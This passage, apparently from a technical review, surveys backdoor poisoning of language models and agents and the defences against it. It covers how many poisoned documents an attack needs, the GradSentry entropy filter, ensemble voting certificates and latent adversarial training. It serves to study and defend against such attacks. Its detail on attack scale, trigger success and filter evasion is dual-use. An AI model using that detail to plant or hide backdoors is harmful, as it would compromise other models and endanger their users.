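Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, studied a more dangerous kind of backdoor, meant to make an agent issue a command of the attacker's choice. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on poisoned text, then fine-tuned them on clean data into agents that issue commands on a user's computer. The backdoor survived fine-tuning when 0.1% of the text was poisoned, which they estimate is about 500,000 short documents. The largest agent produced the command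 at least once in 32 tries on 93% of prompts with one kind of trigger and on 10.5% with another. For a single try, the figures were 51% and 2%.

The attack failed in all five runs with 250 documents. These documents averaged about 200 tokens, compared with about 1,700 for those of Souly and colleagues, so the tests are not quite equivalent. With 2,500 of the shorter documents, which is a closer match in the total amount of text, the finished agents produced the command on at most 1.4% of prompts.

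The same number of poisoned documents also had different effects on models of different sizes. With 50,000 documents and the weaker trigger, the attack worked on 0.6% of prompts for the smallest model, 21% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest, each trained on an amount of text suited to its size. Each figure comes from a single run, and repeated runs at higher poisoning rates varied widely. Still, the results give little reason to expect that 250 documents are enough for every behaviour.

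The evidence is also mixed on whether larger models are more at risk. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the success rate of the stronger trigger rose with model size, from 13% to 52% to 93%. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports the opposite trend for poison that uses no trigger and makes a model prefer one name over another. After fine-tuning, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15%. Clean fine-tuning data may correct a general preference more easily than a response to a trigger that never appears in the data.

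### One document in a million

If an average document has 1,000 tokens, the 13-billion-parameter model was trained on about 260 million documents, and 250 poisoned ones are roughly one in a million. A filter that catches 90% of the poisoned documents and wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones would remove 225 poisoned documents and 2.6 million clean ones. About one flagged document in 11,600 would be poisoned, and there would be too many to check by hand.

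Deleting the flagged documents unread may be acceptable, since it removes only 1% of the text. It would also leave 25 poisoned documents, and an attack with 100 failed. But the attacker can easily plant more. A filter that catches 90% of poisoned documents would leave 250 of 2,500, and one that catches 99% would leave 250 of 25,000. Hu and colleagues conclude that filters need to find nearly all the poisoned documents.

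The filter's ability to detect poison therefore matters more than how much clean text it discards. An ordinary check for text quality would probably reject many of the documents in the 250-document study, because several hundred random tokens in a row are conspicuous. Hu and colleagues, however, use poison written in ordinary prose, and they regard checking an agent's commands before it runs them as more practical than relying on clean data.

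Small poisoned shares are a particular problem for spectral methods, because the signal these methods detect shrinks with the share. If one training example in a million is poisoned, the sufficient condition of Tran and colleagues is met only when the clean and poisoned averages are at least about 2,500 standard deviations apart.

### GradSentry

A fine-tuning dataset is small enough to examine sample by sample. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, score each sample by how it would change the model, without comparing it with other samples. Their method has six steps:

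1. Compute the gradient of the loss on one sample with respect to the model's output layer, which turns internal activations into a score for every possible token. This gradient is a large matrix.
2. Keep only the first eighth of its rows and columns, to save time.
3. Find the 16 largest singular values σ₁ to σ₁₆, which measure how strongly the gradient acts along its main directions.
4. Convert them into shares, pⱼ = σⱼ / Σσ, and compute the normalised entropy H = −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ / log 16.
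5. Plot the distribution of H over all samples and put the threshold at the lowest point between its two peaks. If there are no two clear peaks, use 0.7.
6. Delete every sample above the threshold and fine-tune on the rest.

The entropy is near 0 if one direction dominates and 1 if all directions are equally strong. For example, with four singular values instead of 16, shares of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% give an entropy of 0.12, and shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% give 0.92. Zhao and colleagues found that poisoned samples have higher entropy than clean ones. In their explanation, a clean sample mostly reinforces what the model already does, whereas a poisoned sample trains it both to keep the normal answer and to link the trigger to the attacker's text, which spreads the gradient over more directions.

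The GradSentry filter was tested on Llama-2-7B with four question-answering datasets and four kinds of trigger, from rare words to a biblical style. In each of the 16 tests, 10% of the samples were poisoned, and the backdoor made the model's answers include a sentence with a malicious link. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded in 50–99.5% of attempts. GradSentry found every poisoned sample and reduced the success rate to zero, taking 20–50 milliseconds per sample.

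Two older filters based on clustering did almost as well at this poisoning rate, and one of them often deleted fewer clean samples. GradSentry found all the poison at every rate from 1% to 90%, while the clustering filters became unreliable at very low and very high rates. On datasets with no poison, GradSentry kept 97% of the samples on average, compared with 73% and 79% for the other two. It did worst on WebQA, a set of 3,401 web-search questions, where it discarded about a tenth of the samples when none were poisoned. When 10% were poisoned, over 40% of the samples it removed were clean, judging by its reported scores.

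Zhao and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack that surrounds the trigger and the malicious sentence with more ordinary text, but the filter still caught everything. All their attacks used the same malicious sentence, so the results may partly reflect how unusual that sentence is. They acknowledge that an attacker could instead search directly for poisoned samples with low entropy, which they did not test.

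The smallest share they tested, 1%, is also much larger than a fixed-count attack needs. Fifty poisoned examples among 100,000 are 0.05%, too few to form a visible second peak, so the method would probably fall back on its preset threshold. In pretraining, the share would be another 500 times smaller. Even at 0.06%, its lowest false-positive rate on clean data, the filter would wrongly flag about 156,000 documents in a clean corpus of 260 million.

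Some poisoned data may contain nothing that a filter can detect. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports an attack that survived all 11 data-level defences the researchers tried.

### Voting on every token

In principle, a partition ensemble should work well against an attack that uses a small fixed number of documents. If 250 poisoned documents fall at random into ten parts, each model trains on about 25, far fewer than the 100 that failed to poison a model. The attacker would need about 2,500 to give every model 250, or 1,500 to poison a majority if they could target six of the ten parts. Nobody appears to have tested this in pretraining.

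The vote-gap certificate takes no account of such a threshold, so certifying an answer against 250 inserted documents still requires at least 500 models.

Certification is also more complicated for text, because a classifier gives one answer while a language model produces hundreds of tokens, each of which depends on those before it. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, let the models vote on every token. Each model receives the prompt and the answer so far and votes for the next token, and the winning token is added to the answer. Each position has its own certificate, and a passage is only as safe as its weakest position. If an attacker cannot change any of the first ten tokens with three poisoned samples, the models always receive the same text for the eleventh vote.

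Requiring every token to stay the same is often too strict. Suppose 20 models answer a harmful request, and eight vote to begin with "Sorry", seven with "I" and five with "Unfortunately". One switched vote can change the opening from "Sorry" to "I", which does no harm if both lead to a refusal. The dangerous opening would be "Sure", which received no votes. To tie it for first place, the attacker has to switch five votes to it, three from "Sorry" and two from "I", so that all four words have five votes each.

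Ghitu and Wicker call the guarantee that nothing changes "stability" and the guarantee that a specified unwanted text cannot appear "validity". Their algorithm for validity repeats the calculation in the example. It takes votes from the leading token until it is level with the second, then from both until they are level with the third, and gives each vote to the unwanted token until that token wins. The number of votes moved is a lower bound on the number of poisoned samples the attacker needs.

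They measured both guarantees for 20 copies of OLMo-1B, a small open model, each trained on a different part of a dataset in which people had chosen the better of two answers. For validity, the unwanted text was a helpful but potentially unsafe answer from the dataset. They assumed the model had already begun this answer and asked whether poison could make it continue.

| Guarantee | 1 change | 5 changes | 9 changes |
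|---|---|---|---|
| First token stays the same | 94.6% | 70.2% | 45.5% |
| First token stays the same, with run-off | 100% | 96.3% | 62.0% |
| First token cannot be the unwanted one | 100% | 99.1% | 54.8% |
| Average number of tokens certain to stay the same | 6.1 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| Average number of tokens safe from the unwanted text | 20.8 | 19.3 | 9.2 |

Twenty models can withstand at most nine changes with certainty. Even against a single poisoned sample, the stability guarantee covers only the first few words of an answer. The validity guarantee extends further, but it protects only against texts the defender has specified in advance.

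### What the ensemble achieved against a real attack

Ghitu and Wicker also tested an attack that poisoned 10% of the preference data, far more than the certificate covers. When a prompt ended in "What do you think?", the backdoor made the model bring up a chosen subject. They measured success as the increase in how often the subject appeared compared with a clean model. With "Trump" as the subject, the increase was 35.7% for a single OLMo-1B model and 1.49% for the ensemble of 20. The ensemble had a smaller increase than the single model in all 24 tests, which covered three models, four subjects and two settings for the randomness of the output. Its largest increase was 5.7%, in a test where the single model's was 48.9%.

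With 10% of the data poisoned, every part contains poison, and each of the 20 models could have learned the backdoor. They probably learned less of it because they trained for less time. To keep the total computation equal, Ghitu and Wicker trained the single model for 5,000 steps and each ensemble member for 250. At 80 examples per step, the single OLMo-1B model processed about 40,000 poisoned examples, counting repeats, and each ensemble member about 2,000. Ghitu and Wicker did not report results for a single model trained for 250 steps, which would have shown how much of the improvement came from the voting.

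### Why this suits fine-tuning better than pretraining

Splitting the data in pretraining limits what each model can learn, though it does not necessarily increase the total computation, because each sample still goes to only one model. Dividing 260 billion tokens among 500 models leaves 520 million tokens each. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with 26 million parameters, while the undivided text could train one with 13 billion. The small models would write far worse text, and voting could hardly make up for it.

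In fine-tuning, every model starts from the same network, already trained on language, so a small part of the data can be enough for each one. In another experiment, Ghitu and Wicker divided 50,000 examples of software tool use among 500 copies of a model with one billion parameters, 100 each. They trained only small add-ons to the network, so setting up and training all the copies took less than two hours on one graphics card. The ensemble chose the right tool in 67% of cases, compared with 40% for the model without fine-tuning. The certificate, which covers wrong choices as well as right ones, guarantees that in at least half the test cases an attacker would have needed to change 249 or more training examples, about 0.5% of the data, to make the ensemble choose a different tool.

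On one graphics card, an answer took 150 seconds instead of 0.3 because all 500 models had to run in turn. Running them at the same time would remove the delay but require far more hardware. When Ghitu and Wicker trained only the last three layers of each model and shared the rest, answering was about six times faster, but accuracy fell to 54% and the median number of changes fell to 163.

If the shared network learned a backdoor in pretraining, all 500 models start with that backdoor, and the certificate for the fine-tuning data does not cover it.

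### Perturbing activations instead of text

A defender can in principle apply adversarial training to a network that already contains a backdoor, without finding the 250 documents. For text, however, the inner loop's search is hard because tokens can only be swapped for other tokens, not changed in small steps as pixel values can. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 125 trillion possible three-token triggers. Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) found in *Sleeper Agents* that ordinary adversarial training can leave a backdoor in place and even teach the model to recognise its trigger more precisely.

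Latent adversarial training moves the perturbation inside the network. Let h(x) be the activations at some middle layer and g the remaining layers. The training then solves

minimise over θ: average of max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(g(h(x) + δ), y)

Activations are continuous, so the search for δ can follow the gradient. The search also does not need the trigger, because a trigger works by producing certain activations. If the inner loop finds similar activations, training can break their link with the unwanted behaviour.

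In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) used latent adversarial training to remove backdoors without any examples of the trigger. In tests on image classification, text classification and text generation, it usually outperformed ordinary adversarial training, both on clean data and against kinds of attack absent from training. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2024) developed a targeted version in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*. Its inner loop pushes the model towards a specific unwanted response, such as complying with a harmful request. This version removed backdoors from language models more effectively than fine-tuning without the perturbations.

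The targeted version requires the defender to know what the backdoor does, but not what triggers it. Both versions also depend on the inner loop reaching the activations that the trigger produces. If the limit is too small, the loop may miss them. If it is too large, training may force the model to resist activations that no real text would cause and so weaken its normal abilities. Both studies appeared before the 250-document result, and neither tested a backdoor planted by so few documents during pretraining.
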